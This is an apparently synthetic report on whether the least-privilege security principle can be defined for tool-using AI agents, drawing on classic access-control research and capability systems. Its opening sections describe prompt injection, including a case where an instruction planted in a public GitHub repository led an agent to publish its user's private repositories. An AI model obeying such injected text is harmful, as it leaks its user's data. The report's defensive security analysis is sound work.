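# Whether least privilege is well defined for general-purpose AI agents

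## Least privilege, AI agents and the question

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or user should hold only the rights its job requires. A backup program, for example, has to read files and write copies of them, but an administrator who follows the rule does not let it install software, because it has no need to. The rule is about fifty years old, and security engineers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. The difficulty is that a general-purpose agent's job is whatever its user types next, so it isn't obvious that the agent needs any fixed set of rights, or that anybody could list them before the work starts.

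### The wording and the purpose

The early wording comes from Jerome Saltzer, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on Multics, a system that let many people share one large machine. The fourth of five design principles in his 1974 paper, *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, was that "every program and every privileged user of the system" should run with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the rule the form that people still quote, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They dropped "privileged" before "user", so that the rule covered everybody, and changed "the least amount of privilege" to "the least set of privileges". The second change matters because one of two different amounts is always smaller, but two sets of rights may each contain a right that the other lacks, so that neither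 is a subset of the other.

The current official wordings come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its glossary entry *least privilege* includes one from the agency's main catalogue of security controls, in which each entity receives "the minimum system resources and authorizations that the entity needs to perform its function". Another, from an introductory handbook, restricts users and the processes that act for them to what their "assigned tasks" require. A payroll program's job, function and assigned task are much the same thing, but an agent's function may be "help with software" all year while its task changes every ten minutes.

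Saltzer's first reason for least privilege, in 1974, was that it reduces the ways in which privileged programs can interfere with one another. With fewer possible interactions, one can become confident that improper uses of privilege do not occur, and there are fewer programs to audit if a question of misuse arises. He listed smaller accidents as a further benefit. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder reversed the order, putting the limit on damage from accident or error first. Neither passage mentions attackers, though "improper" uses of privilege surely include theirs, and the 1975 paper considers intruders throughout, including those who are legitimate users. The same reasoning applies to attackers, because whoever takes control of a program gains its rights, and a program with fewer rights gives them less to abuse.

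Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and they thought the principles worked best as warnings. If a design violates one, the designer should review it carefully but may decide that the violation doesn't matter. Such a warning can be useful even if nobody can say exactly what the least set of privileges is, but a rule that software has to enforce automatically needs a more definite answer.

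### Rights, agents and tools

A privilege, or permission, is a right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a particular file. Access control records these rights and checks requests against them. On Multics, each stored segment of data had a list of names, with letters beside each name for reading, writing and executing. When a running process tried to use the segment, the system compared the process's identifier with the list and refused access if it found no match. Each name stood for a principal, which is the person, program or agent to which an owner grants rights and the system attributes actions. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the "unit of accountability".

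A principal's privilege set is all the privileges it holds at a given time, and over-privilege is whatever that set contains beyond what the job requires. A privilege set is sufficient if the principal can complete the job with it. A sufficient set is minimal if removing anything from it would make it insufficient, and least if it is contained in every other sufficient set. A job can have several minimal sets, for instance when either of two tools would do, and it then has no least set.

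In this report, an AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop. A tool is an operation such as reading a file or sending a message. The model reads the task and picks a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks again until it judges the task complete. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. To use those services, the agent also needs a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that a service accepts as evidence that the holder has certain permissions.

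Over-privileged agents are so worrying because of prompt injection, in which text placed in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, steers the agent towards actions its user did not ask for. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already has a credential. Through the injected text, the attacker can also exploit rights that the agent holds but does not need. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task requires them. The paper treats least privilege as a necessary defence against injection, to be combined with others that keep instructions apart from data.

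### A coding assistant on GitHub

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example that combines all these parts. A developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in repositories, through GitHub's MCP server. The developer logs the assistant in with an older type of access token with a broad scope. The assistant can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can reach. The developer first asks it to summarise the open issues (bug reports and suggestions) of one repository. The assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository to do this. The other tools, and all access to other repositories, are over-privilege.

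Attackers can exploit the excess. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Invariant Labs of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that only allowed the agent to read the one repository would have prevented the attack.

The rule is easy to apply to the first task. But the developer next asks the assistant to repair a failing build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program and tests it. The assistant has to write code to do this, so a token that grants only the access needed for the first task is no longer sufficient. The third request may concern a different repository.

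The developer could keep the narrow token and approve each extension when the assistant asks for it. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that this works well, and cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure suggests that prompts seldom stop an action, though it doesn't by itself prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

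Whether a right is excessive therefore depends on what the user has just asked for. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their definition of over-privilege on this in *SkillScope*, which studies skills, the bundles of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. An action of a sensitive type, such as sending data out or running a command, is over-privileged if the current request does not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. One of their examples is a skill for analysing repositories that gathers details of the user's machine and sends a report to an outside address. This is acceptable if the user asked for a report with those details and wanted it synchronised, but excessive if the user only wanted a local summary of recent changes. By the same test, the coding assistant needs the right to write code during the repair, but that right is excessive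 while it is only summarising the issue.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a suspect action was necessary by removing or disabling it, running the skill again and checking whether the task still succeeded. They confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 publicly available skills, just under 10%. This suggests that it is possible to say what is excessive for many concrete requests. However, their system generated the requests from the skills themselves, so the count is weaker evidence about the vague, open-ended requests people make of agents.

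Over-privilege predates AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically when a project changes) to be over-privileged. Such figures show that people fail to follow least privilege, not that it is undefined. Some unused permissions may also be necessary, such as those for a job that runs once a year.

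### Three complaints that run together

Guidance for agents still recommends least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as Principle 1 for agents, under which an agent's capabilities should be reduced to the minimum needed for its current task and adjusted as the task develops. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes least privilege as both more important and harder to achieve for agents, because their value lies in flexibility, which tempts developers to give them many tools at the start. The paper recommends defining least privilege at several levels, including the tools an agent can see, the recipient or amount in a particular call, and the rights the agent passes to a sub-agent.

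Researchers disagree about how far this can succeed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that least privilege for each task is feasible because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so a system can compute the permissions when somebody assigns it. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that no single static permission set can achieve least privilege for general-purpose agents. Strictly, both could be right, since a system could compute a new set for each task even if no single set works for all of them.

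In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NIST centre that runs the project, the NCCoE, is still taking comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

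Sceptics tend to state their doubts all at once. For example, *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on identity for agents, says in a few sentences that agents can try multiple paths to a goal, that they do so unpredictably, and that even under strictly limited authorisation they may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a stray credential. These worries are reasonable, but as an objection to least privilege they contain at least three different claims.

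One claim is that no minimal set of permissions exists, or that no single one does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes a language model as something that "represents all possible programs at once", which could support the strong version. If least privilege is defined by the needs of such a model, the list of needs has no natural end. The weaker version is that each task has a minimal set but may have more than one. The assistant might repair the build by changing the source code or by changing the build's configuration. These could require different permissions, and the request to repair the build doesn't specify which method to use.

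Another objection accepts that a minimal set of rights exists but doubts that anyone can know it in time. This worry is behind the question from Booth and colleagues. The assistant may learn that the fault lies in a second repository only when it reads the error log. The developer can look up which rights the repair used once it is finished, but the assistant needs its token before it starts.

The remaining complaint is that an agent can do harm even if the developer knows a minimal set of permissions and grants exactly that. The right to write code that repairs the build is also a right to write code that damages it. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar concession about their proposal to cap how much extra authority an agent can hold over time. They say the cap "limits exposure rather than harm", because a disclosure can happen in seconds. The stray credential in NIST's post is a related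 case, since an agent may be able to bring about more than its granted permissions allow.

These claims call for different remedies. If a task has several minimal sets, somebody has to choose among them on other grounds, and better forecasting won't help. If the minimal set becomes known too late, a system could hold back part of the grant until the agent shows a need for it. If even the correct set permits serious harm, something other than the list of rights has to limit that harm. So the answer may differ by complaint and by task. Two read-only tools are an uncontroversial answer for the issue summary. A developer who asked the same assistant to "keep my projects in good shape" would find it much harder to say what access it needs.

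## What the classic formulation assumes about a program's needs

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This wording depends, more than it appears to, on the program's needs being fixed and known in advance. Its meaning is clear for a nightly backup program, because the program's code and job stay the same from night to night and an administrator can list the files it reads and writes before it starts.

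The classic formulation assumes that "the job" stays the same for as long as the program holds its privileges. What is "necessary" also depends on the code, because two programs can do the same job in different ways. If one backup program records its earlier backups in a database and another in a plain file, only the first needs access to the database. A "least set" exists only if one sufficient set is contained in all the others. Somebody must also be able to list the privileges in order to grant them before the program uses them. Saltzer and Schroeder don't state these assumptions, but they rely on them when they claim that least privilege reduces the interactions among privileged programs to "the minimum for correct operation", which nobody can find without knowing what correct operation involves.

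The same sentence also covers "every user", though, and people, unlike fixed code, decide how to do their work as they go along. Nobody can list in January every file that an accountant will open by December. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary notes that people use the word "user" imprecisely, for an individual who is accountable for "some identifiable set of activities", which is much less specific than a list of steps. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger lists for certain flights. The airline might keep those lists from the reservation agent so that, if the police ask for one, the right level of management reviews the request. These rights follow from each employee's position and the airline's view of who should decide what, rather than from a calculation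 of the smallest set of rights a reservation agent needs to do the job.

Saltzer and Schroeder's example of least privilege, the military "need-to-know" rule, also concerns people. Under that rule, somebody judges whether a person's duties call for a particular document. The paper's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that a human can consider whether they need it. The paper also treats later changes to access as at least as important as the initial settings. This is good evidence that Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principle to cover people whose work is unpredictable. But for people they relied on somebody's judgement of what was reasonable, and a reasonable set of privileges isn't necessarily the least one, so the literal wording fits programs much better.

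### Sufficient, minimal and least sets

Let P be the set of all privileges a system can grant, and suppose P is finite. For a given job and a given principal, a subset of P is sufficient if it contains enough privileges for that principal to do the job. A sufficient set is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set, and least if it is contained in every sufficient set.

With these definitions, a minimal set exists whenever a sufficient set does. Since P is finite, it has only finitely many subsets, so at least one sufficient set has the fewest privileges. That set is minimal because any proper subset of it would have fewer privileges and so can't be sufficient. The argument doesn't depend on anything about programs, so it applies equally to people and AI agents, provided that each set of privileges either is or isn't sufficient. Anyone who claims that a job has no minimal set therefore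 has to argue that no set is sufficient, that there are infinitely many privileges, or that the job is too vague to settle whether a set is sufficient.

Finding a minimal set of privileges is harder than proving that one exists. The obvious method is to remove privileges one at a time and stop when every further removal breaks the program. This is only reliable if adding privileges never breaks a working program. Suppose a program runs correctly with full access to its cache or with none, but crashes if it can only read the cache or only write to it. An engineer who starts with both rights can't remove either one alone without causing a crash, so the method stops there, although the program needs neither.

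A least set is a stronger requirement. Suppose that the job has at least one sufficient set, and let I be the set of privileges that every sufficient set contains. A least set exists exactly when I is itself sufficient. If I is sufficient, it is least, because it lies inside every sufficient set by definition. Conversely, any least set L lies inside every sufficient set, so it lies inside I. L is also sufficient, so I lies inside L. Therefore L equals I, which means that I is sufficient and that the job can't have two different least sets.

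The privileges in I are strictly necessary, because the principal can't do the job if any one of them is missing. But having all of them may not be enough. Suppose a program must deliver a report and can either email it or put it in a shared folder. The sufficient sets are {email}, {folder} and {email, folder}. The first two are minimal, but there is no least set because neither contains the other. No privilege belongs to all three sets, so I is empty, and the program can't deliver the report with no privileges.

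The example also causes trouble for tests of over-privilege that remove one thing at a time. Wu and colleagues' study of agent skills defines an action as excessive if the agent could complete the task without it. The program needs either email or the folder, so each counts as excessive when tested alone, even though the program can't complete its task without at least one of them. Reading Saltzer's earlier phrase, "the least amount of privilege", as a count doesn't help, because both minimal sets here contain one privilege. Counting is also a poor measure because the right to read a public notice and the right to rewrite the password file each count as one.

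### When a program has a least set

A fixed program has a least set if it fails whenever the system refuses an access. To see why, let X be the set of all inputs that the job includes, where an input is everything from outside the program that affects a run, such as configuration files and the time of day. For each input x in X, let A(x) be the set of privileges that the program uses on x if the system refuses nothing. Let U be the union of these sets, which contains every privilege that the program uses on at least one input. Suppose that the program completes the job on every input when it holds all the privileges in P.

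U is sufficient because a program that holds U is never refused a privilege on any input in X, so it runs exactly as it would with every privilege. Now take any set S that lacks some privilege p in U. The program uses p on some input in X. With only S, it is refused on that input, at p if not earlier, and fails, so S is not sufficient. Every sufficient set must therefore contain all of U, which makes U the least sufficient set.

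Cowan, Beattie and colleagues, in *SubDomain*, give a list that approximates U for a small server program. SubDomain is an extension to Linux that confines each program to the files on its list, and one of their examples is wwwcount, which counts visits to web pages. Its nine-line list lets it read system libraries, a few system settings including the time zone, its own configuration file and its own data. It may write only to its log and the directory that holds the counts. An attacker who took over the program could falsify the counts but couldn't rewrite the website.

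Cowan and colleagues designed SubDomain for programs, not users. The list is the same whoever runs wwwcount, so a developer can ship it with the software. This assumes that a program's needs can be enumerated, which is reasonable for a hit counter. The list probably isn't strictly minimal, though. Three of its lines use wildcards to cover groups of files, which keeps the list short but presumably includes some files that wwwcount never opens.

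U can also be much larger than what the program needs at any one moment. If wwwcount keeps a separate file of counts for each page, a single visit touches only one file, but U includes all of them because a visitor may ask for any page. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a more serious case in the SSH daemon, a server program that lets people log in to a machine remotely. In its older design, the process that handled each connection kept full administrator rights throughout. It needed them only for a few operations, such as opening a new terminal or using the machine's private key when the two sides renewed their encryption, but it could never give them up because it might need to perform those operations at any time.

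Provos and colleagues solved the problem by rewriting the program so that a process without special privileges handles the network traffic and asks a separate privileged process to carry out particular operations. The privileged process checks each request, and it accepts different requests once the user has logged in. People can log in as before, but a flaw in the unprivileged code no longer gives an attacker control of the machine. The least set of privileges therefore depends on both the program and its job, and a programmer can sometimes reduce what most of the code needs without changing the job.

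If a program won't start without access to the user's address book, that access is in U, even if the program's job is to display the weather. U depends on the code as written, including anything a careless or dishonest programmer put there.

Requiring the program to fail at every refusal is a strong condition. When SubDomain refuses an access, the program receives an ordinary error, the same one it would get for a file with the wrong permissions. The program's response depends on its code. If it stops, the argument for U holds. If it skips the step and still does its job, the privilege wasn't necessary and U is too large. If it tries something else, there may be no least set at all. Suppose wwwcount wrote to the system's log whenever it couldn't write to its own. Either right would then be enough, so neither would be necessary, just as with the email and the shared folder. An AI agent can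 easily behave like this, because the model receives the error message and may pick another tool.

Sometimes it isn't even clear whether the program has done its job. If wwwcount couldn't read the time-zone setting and recorded visits in Greenwich time, the website's owner would have to decide whether that was good enough, because studying the code wouldn't settle it.

### Why the least set is hard to compute

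Even when U exists, no method can compute it for every program, because no algorithm can correctly determine for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

Whether a program ever makes a given access is undecidable, meaning that no checker can answer the question correctly for every program. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever reads a particular file F. To find out whether some program Q stops, we could write a new program that first runs Q with no access to F and then reads F. The new program reads F if and only if Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

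This rules out a single method that works for all programs. Someone can still work out U for a particular program such as wwwcount, and programmers often answer such questions by reading the code. Undecidability can make a program's needs hard to know, but it doesn't support the claim that they don't exist, because U is still defined even if nobody can compute it.

In practice, engineers approximate U. They can analyse the code and grant the set C of privileges it might use, or run the program and grant the set R of privileges it did use. U lies inside C if the analysis misses nothing the code could do, and R lies inside U if the recorded runs use only inputs that belong to the job. If both conditions hold and R equals C, both sets equal U, but C usually contains privileges that R does not.

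Suppose wwwcount opens a backup file when its counts are damaged, and also contains leftover code for an old file format that no website still uses. A recording made on an ordinary day would miss the backup file, and the program would fail when it needed that file. Code analysis would include the backup file, but probably also the files for the old format.

*Access Rights Analysis for Java* (Koved, Pistoia and Kershenbaum, 2002) works out the permissions a program requires from its code. Java programs consist largely of methods, pieces of code that call one another, and some methods check for a permission before they do something sensitive. The analysis starts at those checks and works backwards through the calls. Roughly, a method requires any permission that it checks itself, plus every permission required by the methods it can reach. The analysis repeats this step until nothing changes,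 and it always finishes because there are only finitely many permissions to add. It avoids the halting problem because it determines only whether some path through the code leads to the check, not whether the program ever takes that path.

Koved and colleagues give the example of a method that picks one of two files at random and reads it. The analysis can't predict the choice, so it requires permission for both files, which is correct because either could be read. But it also requires permissions for branches that no real input would trigger, and those extra permissions are over-privilege. Koved and colleagues warn that an analysis with many false positives violates least privilege and is of little practical use.

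The excess can be small. *Access-rights Analysis in the Presence of Subjects* (Centonze, Pistoia and Tripp, 2015) reports no false negatives and a false-positive rate of 5% for the libraries analysed, at an average of 103 seconds per library. So a problem that is unsolvable in general can still have good approximate solutions for the software people actually write.

Cowan and colleagues instead find out what a program needs by running it. An administrator starts with an empty list of permitted files, runs the program, checks the system log for refused accesses and adds those files to the list. If the tests don't cover every kind of input the program will receive in use, the list will omit files it needs and the program will occasionally fail. Testers therefore have to know the program fairly well before they can find out what it needs. The administrator also has to consider each file before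 adding it, because the list is meant to confine a program that nobody fully trusts, and such a program may try to open files it shouldn't.

Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, automated much of this. His tool, Systrace, checks a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. During a training run, it adds a rule for each new kind of call. Provos defines a good policy as one that allows only the actions necessary for the program's intended functionality. In principle, one could construct it by listing those actions. But he also says that nobody can define a correct policy without knowing every path an uncompromised program might take through its code, and a training run may miss some of those paths. Systrace can then ask the user about any call the policy doesn't cover. Provos notes that such a call might come from code the program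 hadn't reached before or from an intruder, and the user has to work out which.

Some of a program's needs are not in its code. Ghavamnia and Vanegue's *AMPLE* gives the example of Nginx, a web server that reads the location of the website's directory from its configuration file. Code analysis alone can't find that directory's name. Recording the program as it runs can reveal the name, but common recording tools also grant whole directories that seem likely to be useful, so they can miss some necessary files while allowing many unnecessary ones. AMPLE combines the two methods. It analyses the code to find where the program stores file names, then runs the program just long enough for it to read its configuration, and collects the names. The developer only has to mark where start-up ends.

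Ghavamnia and Vanegue tried this on ten server programs and cut the number of accessible files by over 99%, to an average of fewer than 254 per program. This reduction is relative to a very permissive default: ordinary programs on Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, can read more than 76,000 of its 86,000 files. A list can be 99% shorter than the default and still contain more than U, or lack a file the program will need next month.

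Developers also have a reason to prefer permission lists that are too long. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusing access by default because a mistaken refusal soon comes to light, while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed in normal use. But this also means that developers hear about the refusals and not about the excess permissions. Koved and colleagues describe how people then grant a broad set of rights to keep the program from failing. This may partly explain the cloud identities and GitHub workflows with far more permissions than they use.

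By the early 2000s, enforcing a detailed list was no longer the main obstacle. Provos remarks that earlier tools could already intercept system calls, but somebody still had to specify an accurate policy. Schneider (2003), in *Least privilege and more*, argues more generally that new ways of enforcing security policies make it possible to write a separate policy for each application, but warns that this flexibility might be difficult to use, in theory as well as in practice. The halting problem is one theoretical difficulty, and incomplete tests are a practical one.

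Cowan and colleagues argue that if it is truly difficult to anticipate which files a program needs, the program is probably a significant security threat, and nobody should install it on a machine that has to be secure. This is a consistent way to save the classic formulation, since it limits the principle to programs whose needs somebody can list. It would exclude most general-purpose agents, but arguably also command shells, which receive their jobs as input and which administrators have run on secure machines for decades.

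## Shells, interpreters and plugin hosts

A command shell reads typed commands and starts other programs to carry them out, and it does little else. The access it needs depends on what the user types, such as access to a directory to list it or the right to delete a file to remove it. Shells, which are much older than AI agents, are therefore a problem for any definition of least privilege that starts from the program.

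For the hit counter wwwcount, U was the set of all privileges that the program uses on at least one input. For a shell, U contains all of the user's rights, because the user can type a command that exercises any of them. An administrator who grants exactly U therefore restricts nothing. The set A(x) for a single command x can still be very small, but the shell's needs are not definite until somebody has typed the command.

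Language interpreters, such as Python's, are in the same position, because their needs depend on the script. Browsers and editors have fixed work of their own, but they also load plugins and page scripts that other people wrote, sometimes years after the browser or editor came out. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional systems, "where capability is predefined". This is true of wwwcount but not of a shell. For decades, engineers have had to decide what rights to give programs that take their jobs as input.

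### Inheriting the user's rights

Operating systems usually give a program all the access its user has. When somebody logs in to an ordinary Unix or Windows machine, the shell or desktop runs under that person's account, and so does every program it starts. If one of these programs tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the account may open it. Nobody has to predict what a script will need, and *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) acknowledges that this makes scripts easy to write, since a script can use any resource by naming it.

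The drawback is that every program can do whatever the user can. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of Solitaire, which only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game. On an ordinary system, it could also search the user's email for something to sell. The operating system allows this by design, so Solitaire wouldn't have to exploit a bug.

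*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) traces the problem to an assumption that a program faithfully extends its user's intent. In its example, Barb opens a spreadsheet called killer.xls in Excel. She wrote neither the spreadsheet nor Excel. If she has enabled macros, which are small programs inside a document, the spreadsheet can delete her files or send itself to her friends. The spreadsheet is input that acts with her rights, though Barb may think of it only as data.

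Systems grant rights to accounts partly because access control lists need stable names. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that whoever maintains such a list must know which principals exist. This is manageable for employees, who join and leave infrequently, but not for running programs, which start and stop all the time.

According to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), AI agents that people install on their own machines, such as OpenClaw, also run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Every stage inside the agent has the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one component.

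### Confining each script or plugin

A host can instead keep its own rights and give fewer to the code it loads, as browsers do with the scripts in web pages. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* lists several of the protections browsers use, including the same-origin policy, which restricts the page data that a third-party script can reach, and sandboxed frames, which isolate content from other sites. The browser can apply much the same restrictions to every page without working out what each one needs, because most pages work within those limits.

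The restrictions also block useful behavior. Miller and colleagues observe that Solitaire would be harmless as an applet, a small program confined to a web page, but it couldn't offer to save the score in a file the user chose. Somebody could write a more generous policy for each script or plugin, but they would again face the difficulty of predicting its needs. Leonard (2023) points out that a policy will block a web server's occasional email notifications if the server sent none while the policy was being written. A host could ask the user about each missing right, but Miller and colleagues expect so many dialog boxes that the system would become unusable.

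Java shows how much work detailed confinement can take. Its Security Manager let people grant different permissions to different pieces of code within one running program. Koved and colleagues' analysis looks for this system's permission checks. Java's standard libraries had to include these checks in over 1,000 methods, according to Oracle (2024).

Another 1,200 methods had to raise their own privileges. OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, a proposal from the project that develops Java, gives the example of a program that asks for the local time without permission to read files. Java has to read its own time-zone file to answer, so the time-keeping code must assert a permission that its caller lacks. Reviewers then have to make sure no caller can misuse that permission. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* adds that permissions can interact unexpectedly, so a series of individually safe operations may have an unsafe overall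 effect.

Only a tiny number of applications enabled the Security Manager and, in the OpenJDK project's experience, most of those granted all permissions to all their code. The project deprecated it in 2021 and later decided to disable it permanently. This is evidence that fine-grained permissions inside a large host are hard to maintain and that developers avoid them. Confinement is still possible in some hosts, such as browsers, which routinely confine page scripts.

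Plugins are harder to confine than page scripts because people often install them to change the host itself. Erlingsson and MacCormick, in *Ad hoc Extensibility and Access Control*, use the example of pop-up blockers. A blocker has to learn of every attempt to open a window and stop those that don't come from an approved site. When people first wanted blockers, most browsers had no interface that reported these attempts to plugins, so programmers built blockers that relied on undocumented details of how the browsers worked, which strictly confined plugins could not have done.

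Erlingsson and MacCormick conclude that no set of plugin interfaces can be complete, and that if a platform isolates all its extensions, people will probably circumvent the isolation or the platform will remain a niche product. They admit that these conclusions rest on historical examples and simple economics. The market prediction seems too strong, since the web became popular with confined scripts. The point about completeness is harder to dismiss, because whoever designs the permissions for plugins has to guess what people will want from plugins that don't exist yet.

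### Copying a file with cp and cat

The remaining approach relies on the fact that a request often says which resource it concerns. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first command, the shell starts the program cp and gives it two pieces of text, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". The program then asks the operating system to open the files with those names, the first for reading and the second for writing, and it must already have the right to do so. Since the user might have typed any two names, cp needs the right to read every file the user can read and to write every file the user can write.

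In the second command, the angle brackets are instructions to the shell. The shell uses the user's rights to open foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing before it starts cat. The program receives two file descriptors, numbers that refer to files the process already has open, and it reads from one and writes to the other. It isn't given the file names and doesn't need the right to open any other file, but on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all the user's rights.

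Both commands do the same job, so they need different permissions only because they receive their instructions differently. A file descriptor is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. cp receives only file names, so it needs a right broad enough to cover any name, whereas cat receives descriptors that already include the right to use the files. Miller and Shapiro compare the commands in terms of authority, which also covers what a program can bring about through other programs, but permissions are enough to show the difference when copying a file.

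The claim that cp must operate with all of its user's authority is slightly too strong. It is true only if cp gets its rights before anything has looked at the command. A shell could read the file names in the command and grant access to those files alone, as the Unix shell Plash does. ROX's *New toy* describes how Plash works in practice. If the user types `cat text`, Plash lets cat read the file text and no other. The command `rm text` fails because deleting a file requires write access, so the user has to type `rm => text` instead.

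Plash achieves this without rewriting each program. According to Savannah's *Plash*, it replaces the standard function for opening files with one that sends the request to a file server. If the request succeeds, the server returns an open file descriptor. The program still uses names, as cp does, but it receives the same kind of reference as cat.

The drawback is that the user has to be more explicit. To run `make`, a program that builds software from source files, a Plash user might type `make 'all' + => .`. The quotation marks indicate that "all" is not a file, and the rest of the command gives `make` write access to the whole current directory. The user can't easily grant less access, because the command doesn't list the files `make` will need. Those depend on separate build instructions, which `make` reads after it starts.

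### When adequate rights become known

Miller and colleagues use cp and cat to argue that, in general, people can determine how much authority is adequate only when somebody makes a request. Until then, they have to give a program enough for anything it might be asked to do. This claim is too strong for a program like wwwcount, whose developers can list its files before it runs, but it seems right for shells and interpreters. Least privilege can still be defined for them, since a particular request can have a least set of privileges. The rule therefore has to apply to the request as well as the program.

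The same idea works without typed commands. Polaris, an experimental system from HP Labs, runs each ordinary Windows program in a separate account that starts with almost no rights. When the user double-clicks on a spreadsheet, Polaris gives Excel the right to edit that one file. The user had to pick the file anyway, so Polaris doesn't need a permission prompt, which would ask the user to approve a choice that the program made. Miller and colleagues report that Polaris users regularly leave macros enabled because a malicious spreadsheet can no longer reach their other files.

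Some rights don't fit this pattern. An email program needs to contact a mail server whether or not the user has just clicked on anything, so Miller and colleagues would grant that right in advance. They call it the worst case they have found among programs that ordinary people use, because it needs a dangerous combination of rights. Some program also has to hold the broad rights from which the narrow ones come. The shell that opens files for cat can open any file the user can, and CapDesk, a secure desktop that Miller and colleagues describe alongside Polaris, needs all of its user's authority. A flaw in either would expose all the user's files.

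### SHILL

SHILL is a scripting language in which programs can access files only through capabilities. Moore and colleagues introduce it with a script that grades programming homework by compiling each student's program and running it against a set of tests. A careless student's program might damage the server, and a cheating student's program might leak the tests or copy another student's answer. The script's author may know which rights it needs, but anyone else has to work this out from the code.

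A SHILL script needs a capability to open a file and can't open one by name alone. It receives capabilities from whoever starts it or derives them from others it already holds. For example, a capability for a directory lets it get one for a file inside, but not one for the parent directory. Each script comes with a contract that lists the capabilities it expects and what it may do with each. The contract for grading one submission allows the script to read the submission and the tests, create subdirectories in a working directory, write to a grade log and run the compiler. The contract includes no network capability, so neither the script nor the student's program can use the network.

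To start the grading, a user writes a short second script that has all the user's rights. It can do little except open the necessary resources and pass them to the grading script. If the grading script runs an ordinary program, such as the compiler, SHILL puts that program in a sandbox with only the capabilities that the script supplies.

Moore and colleagues first wrote a 61-line grading script for an ordinary shell and enclosed it in a SHILL sandbox, which required two more scripts of 22 lines each. The sandbox protected the rest of the server but did not protect the students from one another. They then rewrote the grader in SHILL, in 78 lines plus a 16-line starting script, so that the program grading one student had no access to anyone else's submission or results. In another case study, an installer for the Emacs text editor, only the download function could use the network, and the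 uninstaller could remove only the files on a list.

Most of the tasks took at most 1.21 times as long with SHILL as without it. The rewritten grader took 1.13 times as long, although it created 5,371 sandboxes. A search through source code created 15,292 sandboxes and took about six times as long, partly because each sandbox did very little work. Uninstalling Emacs took 6.6 times as long but still less than a second, most of it spent starting the language that SHILL runs on. Giving each request its own rights therefore adds relatively little time when the requests involve substantial work, but it can slow a task considerably when there are thousands of tiny ones.

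Moore and colleagues found that cat, when run in a SHILL sandbox, needed eight capabilities for libraries and configuration files, besides those for the input, the output and the program itself. Miller and Shapiro, by contrast, say that the two file descriptors are all the authority it needs. The extra needs come from the program, not the request, so somebody has to find them with the methods engineers use for fixed programs. SHILL's standard library automates much of this search and bundles the results, so users don't have to supply each file by hand.

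The automation was incomplete. While writing the grader, Moore and colleagues forgot one right in a contract, then learned from error messages that the compiler needed a library directory and that a related tool had to write temporary files. When the script failed, they added the missing rights. Their four case studies are good evidence that expert programmers can write useful scripts this way, but don't establish that ordinary users could read a contract and notice that it lists more rights than the script needs.

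### Requests that don't name their resources

Passing rights with a request works well for scripts because a script identifies its resources exactly, even when it doesn't list them one by one. For example, when a user runs `rm /logs/*.log` to delete log files, the shell turns the pattern into a list of names before it starts rm. With the usual settings, the pattern matches names in /logs that end in ".log", but not hidden files or files in subdirectories. A shell like Plash could give rm access to the files on the list, even if the user didn't know how many there were.

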